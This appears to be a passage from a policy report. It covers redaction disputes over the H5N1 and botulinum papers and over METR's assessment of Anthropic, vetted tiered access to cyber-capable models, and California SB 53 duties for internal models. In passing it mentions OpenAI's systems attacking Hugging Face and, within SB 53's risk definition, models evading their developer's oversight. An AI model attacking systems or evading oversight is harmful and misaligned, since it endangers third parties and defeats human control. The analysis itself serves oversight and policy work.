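Such a law should also provide for emergencies. The CDC never put the ordinary COVID-19 virus on its list, because the registration and reporting rules would have slowed testing and drug development. The agency could exempt laboratories from the rules during a public health emergency, but for no more than 60 days. By the time GAO reported, the pandemic had lasted more than two years, and research on the virus had continued outside the programme throughout.

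## What have disputes over redacted publications shown?

Reviewing an experiment in advance doesn't settle how much to publish afterwards. Scientists and companies sometimes redact a result, publishing it without some of the details. But readers often need those details to judge whether the redaction was necessary. Biologists faced this problem over bird flu in 2011 and botulism in 2013. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November 2026 report on the company have raised it again.

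### Two bird flu papers

By the end of 2011, health authorities had confirmed fewer than 600 human cases of H5N1 bird flu since 2003. More than half of those people died, but the virus rarely spread from person to person. Two research teams with NIH funding, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, studied whether that could change. Both found that a small number of genetic changes could let a bird flu virus, or a hybrid carrying one of its surface proteins, spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

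The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to read both papers before they came out. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the general findings but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could not force them to, but the journals were willing to consider leaving out the details if the government found a way to get them to people who needed them, such as health officials tracking bird flu in Asia and Egypt.

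Nobody managed to build such a system. Someone would have had to decide who had a legitimate need, vet people in many countries, and stop them from passing the details on. American law made this harder. US export rules exempt research that scientists publish openly, so holding the details back could have made them subject to those rules, and sending them to a laboratory in Vietnam might then have required a licence. If a government agency had kept the full papers, people could also have requested them under freedom of information law. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together a small group in Geneva, most of them flu researchers and public health officials. They concluded that redaction was unworkable for these two papers and favoured publishing both in full after a delay.

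The American board met again at the end of March to consider revised papers. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's, and 12 to 6 to support publication of Fouchier's. By then its members had learned that the viruses were less dangerous than many had feared. For instance, ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died from it. The board also thought the details could help countries watch for worrying changes in wild viruses. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained to NIH afterwards that the agenda had been slanted towards publication.

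The lack of any way to share the details privately was also a reason to publish, though it had nothing to do with how dangerous the papers were. Members who thought a paper somewhat dangerous had to choose between giving the details to everyone and keeping them from the health officials who could use them.

The Dutch government also treated Fouchier's submission of the paper to an American journal as an export of controlled know-how under EU rules on dual-use goods. He applied for a licence under protest in April 2012 and got it within days. Erasmus Medical Center then went to court to establish that he had never needed one. A court in Haarlem ruled against the center in September 2013, reading the exemption for basic scientific research narrowly. In 2015 an appeals court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether such papers need a licence. Redacting the paper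 would not have avoided this dispute, because the full text would still have had to cross borders to reach the people entitled to read it.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, about four and six months after the board's first advice. The attempt at redaction delayed publication by several months, and the journals printed the methods anyway. The delay had some value, since the researchers used it to explain more clearly what their viruses could and could not do. But much of the early alarm had come from people who had not read the papers.

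### Botulinum "type H"

In October 2013, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported an unusual botulinum toxin from a baby with botulism. Botulinum toxin is among the most poisonous substances known, and doctors treat botulism with antitoxins that work against particular types of it. Barash and Arnon believed this was an eighth type, which they called H, and that existing antitoxins did not work well against it. They withheld the gene sequence from their paper and from public databases until an effective treatment was available, and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the paper on those terms.

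The case for secrecy depended on the claim that existing treatments would fail, and the secrecy made that claim hard for others to check. The claim did not hold up once other laboratories had the bacterium and its sequence. In late 2014, scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration described the toxin as a mosaic of two known types. Maslanka and colleagues at the CDC reported in 2015, in *A Novel Botulinum Neurotoxin, Previously Reported as Serotype H*, that the existing type A antitoxin neutralised it.

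Barash and Arnon's decision to withhold the sequence was reasonable given what they believed. If they had been right, publishing it early could have led to deaths, and waiting would have done much less harm. But for well over a year, doctors and biodefence planners had reason to think there was a poison they could not treat. An early confidential check by a second laboratory would have added little danger and might have ended the secrecy much sooner.

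### What Anthropic took out of METR's report

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace of research, whether or not METR agreed. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had done so and tell readers whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. It reported that most of its best evidence was missing. It also added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

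According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw material it could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) also lists detailed estimates of how much AI contributes to building new models.

These are among the most important things a regulator would want to know. It is hard to assess METR's rough guess that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration without the detailed estimates, or a forecast of how long the acceleration will last without the evidence on bottlenecks. Readers are left mainly with the benchmark index, which is compatible with a very wide range of estimates. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that its full case is stronger than the one it could publish. That may be right, but METR also cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several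 plausible interpretations, so outside experts who saw all of it might still have disagreed.

A redaction can only cover evidence that the evaluators obtained. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR reached a conclusion on it. Anthropic also refused some of METR's requests for data, according to Radar Digital. Neither decision would appear as a redaction, so readers know about them only because METR disclosed them. An evaluator's account of what it asked for and did not get can therefore be as useful as its list of redactions.

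### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access also let it compare the published version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report with a more detailed private version. The two versions gave noticeably different impressions of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

In the published report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga repeated this on 14 August in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private wording was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

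The published claim of "less than two" was a fair short summary of Anthropic's view, since its central estimate of the acceleration was below two and it thought the true figure was probably lower still. But METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, which is 1.5% short of two, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. METR's suggestion that "roughly two" would have told readers more seems right.

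METR went further and concluded that the published report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Readers got this correction on 5 November, about twelve weeks after Benzinga's article. Until then, anyone relying on the published report would have had little reason to suspect that the July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold, as METR later judged.

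### Danger, commercial secrecy and embarrassment

A company might redact a document because the details are dangerous, because they are valuable to competitors, or because they make the company look bad. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* gives the first two reasons. It says the company removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and text that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. No company is likely to give embarrassment as a reason, so outsiders have to infer it. Asking who could safely read the missing text helps them do so.

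| Reason to redact | Who could exploit the missing text | Who could safely read it | When the reason expires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Danger | Attackers | Vetted scientists and officials | When a defence exists, or the details are public anyway |
| Commercial secrecy | Rival developers | Regulators and evaluators who keep it confidential | When rivals have worked it out for themselves |
| Embarrassment | Critics, regulators, dissatisfied customers | Almost nobody, from the company's point of view | When people stop caring |

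The bird flu and botulism cases were disputes about danger. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's assessment is harder to classify. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Its reason could be commercial, because publishing that information would reduce Anthropic's lead. It could also be safety, because Dario Amodei has called for the whole industry to slow down, and anyone who agrees should not want to help other labs build models faster. An outsider can't tell from the redactions which reason mattered more, because both would lead the company to remove the same text.

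Neither reason explains the August wording well. A rival would learn almost nothing from knowing that Anthropic's estimate was just under two, and an attacker would learn nothing. Embarrassment could explain the wording, since the figure bears on whether Anthropic's models are approaching a level the company itself has treated as a warning. Someone could also have dropped the qualification while shortening the passage. Anthropic gave METR the private report, which a company determined to hide the figure would not have done. An editing mistake therefore seems at least as likely as an attempt to avoid embarrassment, but readers of the published report are just as poorly informed either way.

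A parliamentary dispute may soon make it easier to tell the reasons for redaction apart. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR assessment. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne gave the company a week to hand it over or explain each redaction.

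Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote in a letter that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White gave this single explanation for all the redactions, but conceded that withholding the material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial material, but argued that this did not justify withholding it from a committee doing essential scrutiny. In his view, Anthropic's reasoning reinforced the worry that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

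Byrne's second request is a better test of the company's motives than his first. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to refuse it, because a committee of MPs is not a rival developer. Secrecy would still be a valid concern, since the document might leak and other parliaments would probably ask for the same thing if Anthropic agreed. But the company could address those concerns by letting a few people read the report in a secure room, or by showing it to the UK AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on the security of its models. If it refused those options too, a wish to avoid embarrassment would become a more plausible explanation.

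### Three tests for a fair redaction

Whatever the motive for redaction, a regulator can ask whether the document marks what is missing, whether it explains how the missing text affects the conclusion, and whether someone independent has read the full version.

A redaction mark is most useful if it gives the subject of the missing text and the reason for removing it. The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]", just before an appendix on the security of model weights. Readers of the list can see that something is missing but can only guess at its subject. Barash and Arnon did better in 2013, because their readers knew that the missing item was a gene sequence and why it was withheld.

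A softened sentence is harder to spot than a missing appendix. If a company deletes a qualification without marking the deletion, the remaining text looks complete. A rule on redactions should therefore also cover differences in wording between the full and published versions, at least where they change how confident a reader would be.

In its report on four AI companies earlier in 2026, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. In November it had to tell readers that most of its best evidence about Anthropic was missing. Both statements help readers judge how far to discount the published text. METR's November review of the August Risk Report similarly described all the redactions that were important to its conclusions.

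It would be even better for an evaluator who has read everything to say whether the redacted material makes the risk look higher, lower or about the same. This would seldom reveal a method. If a company redacts only to protect secrets, the missing evidence should be reassuring about as often as it is alarming, but if it redacts to protect its image, the missing evidence will tend to be worse than what it publishes. In the August Risk Report, the private wording on the pace of research was more worrying than the public wording.

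Anthropic has let an independent reader see the redacted text in some of its own reports. For the 2025 pilot, it showed all the redacted text to METR and an internal stress-testing team, and asked both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's comments deserve more weight because the internal team works for Anthropic.

Such a reader can find ordinary mistakes as well as concealment. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR a private supplement for its review of the company's February 2026 Risk Report. The supplement contained the questions from a staff survey, details of follow-up with participants, and some results of internal monitoring. METR could also read five passages of the report that the public could not see. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as negative.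 It agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the evidence in the report was not enough to show this. On that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the company. One miscounted answer matters in a small survey, and readers can rarely find such errors from a summary.

METR cannot be the independent reader of its own assessment of Anthropic. It was fairly open about the pressures on it. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. That risk is a good reason to want a second reader who does not depend on Anthropic's goodwill.

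A release date would be a useful fourth requirement. Barash and Arnon withheld their sequence only until a set condition was met. White called the lack of outside verification a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess, but gave no date for releasing anything. Commercial secrets about AI research probably lose their value quickly, since OpenAI took about five months to match the hacking ability Anthropic had announced. Anthropic could promise to publish most of the missing evidence after a year and to explain each item it still wanted to withhold.

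### How much evidence should the public see?

Writing in a personal capacity in September, before METR's Anthropic assessment appeared, Cotra argued for openness. Because companies' safety claims are still too vague to audit, Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence about the risk of losing control of AI, and to publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust the investigators' honesty, but not their judgment on difficult scientific questions.

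Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn about each other's safety work in enough detail to try it on their own systems. They learn mostly from what others publish, because private sharing between competitors is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry could also help set safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less from moving fast than company employees do, so they might balance safety and speed differently. Finally, outsiders could judge whether an evaluator's investigation was rigorous or friendly, which is hard to tell when the evaluator publishes only a verdict.

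Cotra does not ask for full disclosure. METR's August report on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems had an appendix on its methods but left out the investigators' prompts and code. Cotra thinks a careful reader could still interpret its findings about as well as Cotra could. Readers of the November assessment are much worse off. METR itself says they have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

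Anthropic accepts much of this criticism. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its responsible scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. Like White, McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

This reply conflicts directly with Cotra's first benefit, that companies can learn from one another through published evidence, because Anthropic redacts evidence so that they won't. Both positions can be reasonable if they concern different kinds of information. A detailed account of how Anthropic monitors its models could help other labs make their own models safer, while a detailed account of which training methods gave the largest gains could help them move faster. The difficult cases are measurements that could help with both. An estimate of algorithmic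 progress doesn't explain how to achieve it, but a breakdown by area could help a rival decide where to put its researchers.

The reply is weakest for broad estimates. A rival would not obviously benefit from a rounded figure for AI's share of the acceleration, especially since METR was able to publish its own guess of 80%. If Anthropic released its internal estimates as ranges, without the methods behind them, readers could at least see whether METR's guess was near the middle of the evidence or at one end.

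Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report at all. This is a strong practical argument while access is voluntary, because an evaluator that insisted on publishing everything might never be given access, and the public would then have neither its evidence nor its conclusions. It is a weaker reason to withhold the full report from a government. Mowshowitz thinks the US Congress should see it, along with whatever else Anthropic knows about the subject, and supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena the company.

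## Who gets the stronger version, and who decides?

Byrne asked Anthropic to show a parliamentary committee a document that the public can't read. AI companies take the same approach to their models through tiered access, which gives people different levels of a capability according to who they are and what they need it for. At present Anthropic and OpenAI decide most applications themselves, and the US government has a say over the most powerful tier. It would probably be better for an independent body to check applicants against published criteria. The government could then object on security grounds, and the lab could still cut off an account immediately.

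### From 50 partners to open applications

Project Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion (CTV News, *Anthropic Mythos access to grow four-fold to about 200 Glasswing partners*). Anthropic chose members by how much harm an attack on their software could do. For most of the June group, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if only 200,000 need them, Glasswing covered about one in a thousand.

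In October, Anthropic opened an ongoing process for getting access to the Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access, each with different safeguards lifted. Existing Glasswing members move into the top tier and don't need a new review for current models.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users per organisation | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
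| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Anthropic |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Anthropic |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | Anthropic, with the US government |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's pages on their verification programmes give no membership numbers. So although outsiders know roughly how many organisations joined Glasswing, they don't know how many people can now use a Mythos model.

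### An application, step by step

Suppose an eight-person firm does penetration testing for hospitals, breaking into their computer systems with permission to test them. Fable 5.2 keeps passing the firm's requests to Opus 4.8, so the owner applies for Red Team Access.

She has to prove her identity with a government photo ID, and perhaps a live selfie, and give the firm's legal name, address and registration number. She then describes what the firm does and supplies evidence. The firm would need only one proof if it had a recognised testing accreditation, a recent public credit for finding a software flaw, or full membership of FIRST, an international forum of security teams. It has none of these, so it needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted report, work statement or client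 reference from the past 12 months.

The owner must also attest that the firm has certain security controls, including phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff. Anthropic's software can enforce some of its rules, for example by blocking access until the firm disables long-lived login keys. For the background checks, the published process requires only the owner's attestation.

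Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews. If the firm already qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that while it waits. After approval, the owner can add only members of the team she named in the application. If a larger organisation exceeds its limit of 75 users, all its users lose access until it is back within the limit.

The firm still can't use the model on a hospital's systems, because its approval covers only work on its own. Client work needs a second application, which takes about a week. Usually, the firm's staff run the model and give the hospital only a finished report that they have reviewed. Every tier prohibits some activities, including extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock a service offline.

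According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company by default keeps its usual 30-day record of traffic for vetted users too, and people review what the automated monitors flag. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but the published terms offer no appeal to anyone outside Anthropic.

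A competent and honest firm can still be refused access. In an earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic lists the risk that someone could compel a member to hand over its access, and promises more caution towards organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Both concerns are sensible, but they depend on a firm's country and clients, so the firm can do little about them.

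### How OpenAI's terms differ

OpenAI calls its programme Trusted Access for Cyber, or more recently Daybreak. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual members must show government ID and log in with a physical security key. The programme has two tiers. Members of Daybreak Blue get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the stronger Astra keeps its standard safeguards for them. Members need Daybreak Red to get fewer refusals from Astra, and a further approval to use a specialised model called GPT-6 Cyber.

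OpenAI's contract for companies puts much of the burden on the customer. A member must tell OpenAI at once if it suspects misuse, and may not share its login details or resell access. If someone uses the member's credentials in breach of the terms and harms a third party, the member must cover the cost, with no cap. That gives a large company a strong reason to monitor its staff, but it could deter a small company from joining. OpenAI can also suspend access without a refund whenever it thinks this is necessary to protect its services or its business. Anthropic's published wording is narrower because it ties withdrawal of access to activity that breaks its policies.

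### Fewer routes for biologists

In August, Anthropic was still blocking professional biology and drug development questions on Fable, and most biologists had to use the weaker Opus models. The company had just enrolled the first participants in a life sciences programme built with the US government. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, says only a set of US organisations could then use Mythos 5.1. Life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2, with only the biology safeguards lifted.

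OpenAI limits its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, and it considers their biosafety and security controls. Even a well-qualified researcher cannot join without an institution.

### Do defenders outside the programmes stay exposed?

A water company outside Glasswing may have the same kinds of software flaws as members do, but no equally good tool for finding them. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as strong as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards. Companies outside Glasswing therefore had limited time to prepare.

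They do get some protection through the members. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. But updates to shared software don't help with programs the water company wrote for itself. An update can also show attackers where the flaw was, which puts anyone slow to install it at greater risk.

Anthropic has also begun to give outsiders the model's results without giving them the model. According to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Enterprise customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code. They receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but cannot ask the model to write an exploit. Security companies are building similar products. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for work on open-source software.

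This answers much of the objection for organisations that can afford such products. But a list of flaws is also useful to attackers, so the scheme relies on customers scanning only their own code.

There was also a good reason to start with a small group. By June, flaws were being found faster than people could check, report and fix them, and many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Thousands more organisations searching for flaws would have added to the maintainers' backlog. This is a weaker reason to keep the group small now, since defenders can use the same models to write and check the fixes.

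### Do large firms gain an unfair advantage?

According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing and other participants, so some very rich launch partners could use a scarce model partly at Anthropic's expense. Two partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products and compete with smaller firms that did not have the model.

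Anthropic can reply that it chose partners by how much harm an attack on them would cause, and that large companies maintain the software most people depend on. Any selection on that basis will favour large companies.

How much chosen customers gain depends on how the versions differ. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, so a bank in Glasswing had no advantage in drafting contracts over a bank that bought Fable 5. Mythos Preview was stronger overall than the public model, but the terms limited partners to cybersecurity work. The risk to competition is greater when a lab gives chosen customers a better model for ordinary business, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 in June.

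Anthropic's October programme is better for small applicants. An independent researcher with an ordinary paid subscription can apply for Defense Access and expect an answer in about two days. The limit of 75 users constrains a multinational far more than a firm of eight. But a company in its first year will struggle to get Red Team Access unless it has an accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. Nobody can yet apply to sell a product that lets customers prompt the less guarded model directly.

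### When the government chooses the customers

On 26 June, the day Lutnick exempted chosen institutions from the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that, at the government's request, the company was starting with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI planned a general release within weeks.

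The government may have had more power than a shared list of names suggests. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that Altman told staff the administration would approve customers case by case. The criteria for approval were unclear. OpenAI's wording could describe either sharing the names or seeking approval for them.

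The preview also covered two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra as about as capable as its existing GPT-5.5, so it is hard to see what danger restricting it prevented. OpenAI itself objected in the announcement that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad.

A government with this power could reward companies it likes and punish its critics. There seems to be no public evidence that officials did so in June, but without published criteria, an unfairly excluded company would have struggled to prove it. The best argument for a government role is that officials may know things a lab doesn't, as they believed they did about the South Korean telecoms company. That would justify letting officials object to particular customers, but not letting them choose every customer without giving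 reasons.

Governments can also compete over who tests a model first. OpenAI gave an earlier model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to both CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute so that each could study its abilities and safeguards. In September 2026, the US government reportedly asked labs to let American agencies test new models before the British institute saw them. A government understandably wants to be the first to examine a powerful model built in its own country, but if the release date is fixed, the second tester gets less time. Testing in parallel would give both governments more time to find faults.

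### What if someone steals or misuses a vetted account?

A thief who takes over a vetted account gets abilities that the company would never knowingly have given him. Physical security keys help because a stolen password is no longer enough to log in. But they do little if the thief controls a member's laptop after the member has logged in, so Anthropic's device requirements also matter.

The identity checks can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and told their owners to reapply. In its notice, OpenAI didn't say how many accounts were affected or whether anyone had misused them.

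A company needs records of use to find out what a genuine professional does after passing the initial checks. Some customers are exempt from having Anthropic keep these records. Organisations that already had such an exemption for Fable or Mythos can join the cyber programme without data retention, as long as they use the models internally. Anthropic plans to replace this arrangement with a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud and monitors it automatically. By default, the customer's staff will do any human review.

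Letting a customer's own security team review suspicious requests protects trade secrets, and many companies would refuse to join an access program without this arrangement. But the reviewers might work alongside the person who made the request. A regulator could reasonably require that someone outside the security team see serious alerts, and that the customer report confirmed misuse to the lab.

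### A nonprofit that judges requests

In biology, one research team let an outside body decide who could get its full data. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is asking for something dangerous. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025), a paper in *Science* led by Microsoft researchers, reports that this software missed many harmful proteins the team had redesigned with AI. The team worked with the software's makers on a fix that closed most of the gap, but the full data could still have helped someone evade screening.

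The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code and sorts them into tiers by how dangerous they are. Scientists who want access give their name, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts judges each request. Approved users sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. IBBIS may release material when the danger has passed, and the arrangement provides for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

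The bird flu papers had no such system. Microsoft funded this one with an endowment. That gives the company less influence than a yearly grant would, because it can't threaten to withhold next year's money.

IBBIS has a harder task than an AI lab in one respect. It can't take back a file it has sent or see what the recipient does with it, so nearly all the protection has to come from the initial check. A lab can admit people after a lighter check, as long as somebody watches how they use the model, because it keeps the model on computers it controls or monitors and can close accounts.

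*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a different outside judge for AI tools in biology. Research institutions would vouch for their own scientists and take responsibility for vetting them, much as banks must check their customers to prevent money laundering. Software would also compare the tools' outputs with known dangerous sequences and look for behaviour that doesn't fit a scientist's declared research. The scheme would need no new law. A university knows its staff much better than an AI company does, but it also has a reason to be lenient with them. Independent researchers would have nobody to vouch for them.

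### How to divide the decision

The lab is the best judge of how people are using its model, and it can react fastest. But it earns money from the customers it admits, and it can turn others away without an independent review. The government has better intelligence about foreign threats than a lab or nonprofit can get, but the June restrictions show how easily it can exclude allies or leave applicants uncertain. An independent body has less reason to favour anyone, though it would lack both the lab's records and the government's intelligence.

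Independent bodies already do part of this work. When Anthropic accepts FIRST membership or a testing accreditation as proof, it relies on another organisation's judgment of the applicant. A similar body could check applicants' identity, competence and security for all the labs, and hear appeals. The penetration-testing firm would then apply once instead of separately to each company.

The government would have a fixed period to object to an applicant and would have to give its reasons, confidentially if necessary, to an independent reviewer. For the few teams authorized to attack power grids or flight systems, it makes sense to require the government's explicit approval, because admitting one bad team could do enormous harm. The lab could still suspend any account immediately, with a review afterwards.

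A shared body would create a new danger, since an impostor who fooled it could get into every lab's programme at once. Each lab would still need to monitor its own users and have a quick way to warn the others when it suspends an account.

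## What does the law require for a model that is never released?

A lab has few legal duties in the United States for a model it never releases, and it can meet most of them without telling the public. California requires large developers to publish general rules for their internal models and to send a state agency confidential summaries of the risks. New York will require much the same from 1 January 2027. The federal government relies on voluntary cooperation. EU law requires more, but it probably doesn't cover a model that an American company uses only in America.

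### What California requires

California's SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a lab can't avoid the law by not releasing its model. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts any later fine-tuning towards that total.

Most of the duties on internal use apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Anthropic and OpenAI are far above that threshold. A start-up that lived on investors' money and used its model only for research would be below it, however strong the model was.

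A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework has to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. It also has to describe how the company secures unreleased weights and how it reviews the risks before releasing a model or using one "extensively internally". The law sets no standard for any of this, so a lab with weak precautions complies if it describes them honestly and follows them.

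The lab must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the lab chooses and reports to the office. The law doesn't set how many assessments a lab must make. That depends on the lab's own framework, so a lab that promised few assessments would have few summaries to send.

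The public gets details about a particular model only when the lab deploys it, which means making it available to a third party for use. The lab must then publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report.

An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish risk assessments of internal models too. Lawmakers removed that requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September hearing. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The new maximum is 0.2% of the minimum revenue at which a developer counts as "large".

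### Which risks count?

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will cause a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must cause the incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

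If a criminal directed a model as skilled at hacking as Mythos Preview, step by step, through an attack on a power grid, the attack would have meaningful human oversight (the criminal's). It would therefore not fit the second category, and it would not fit the other two either. On a literal reading, Anthropic could have left the most obvious misuse of Mythos Preview out of its summaries to the state. Anthropic's own framework may well cover more than the law requires, but that extra coverage would be voluntary.

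The definition is stricter in one respect than the argument Anthropic made in June. The law excludes risks from information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A lab therefore can't excuse dangerous information from its model by showing that a rival's model gives the same answer.

### What the state can learn, and when

A summary filed every three months can easily miss an internal period as short as Mythos Preview's six weeks. If Anthropic had filed one on 23 February, the day before its staff got the model, the next would have been due on 23 May, well after the public announcement. If filing dates fall at random, a six-week internal period has a 46% chance of including one (42 days out of about 91). SB 53 also doesn't require the summary to include the models' names, their test scores or the number of staff using them.

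Summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The office may pass reports of safety incidents to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the sentence that allows this doesn't mention the summaries. The yearly public report that the office must produce from January 2027 covers only incidents.

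This secrecy makes the duty hard to enforce. In September a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of possibly breaking SB 53 when it released its Astra models. The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Right or wrong, the group could make this accusation because it knew about the release and could look for the assessments. If a lab failed to file a summary on an internal model, only the lab and a few state officials could notice.

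Employees are the other possible source of information. SB 53 protects staff who work on safety risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. Lawmakers removed contractors from these protections before the bill passed.

A lab may redact the documents it publishes only to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. But the law doesn't require the lab to explain how the missing text affects its conclusions, or to let anyone independent read it.

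SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban might cover a published report that softens the private version, as Anthropic's August report did when describing the pace of its research. A lab has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. That defence would probably protect Anthropic's wording.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the web summary of a report on how to put SB 53 into practice, describes the basic approach, in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. For internal models, California has so far put mostly the first part in place. Its emergency office can read a lab's summary, but nothing in SB 53 lets it test the model or demand the data behind the summary.

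Two newer California laws may help. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The announcement *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists both as recently signed and recommends making independent testing mandatory, which suggests that labs don't yet have to use these organisations.

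### A hack that no one had to report

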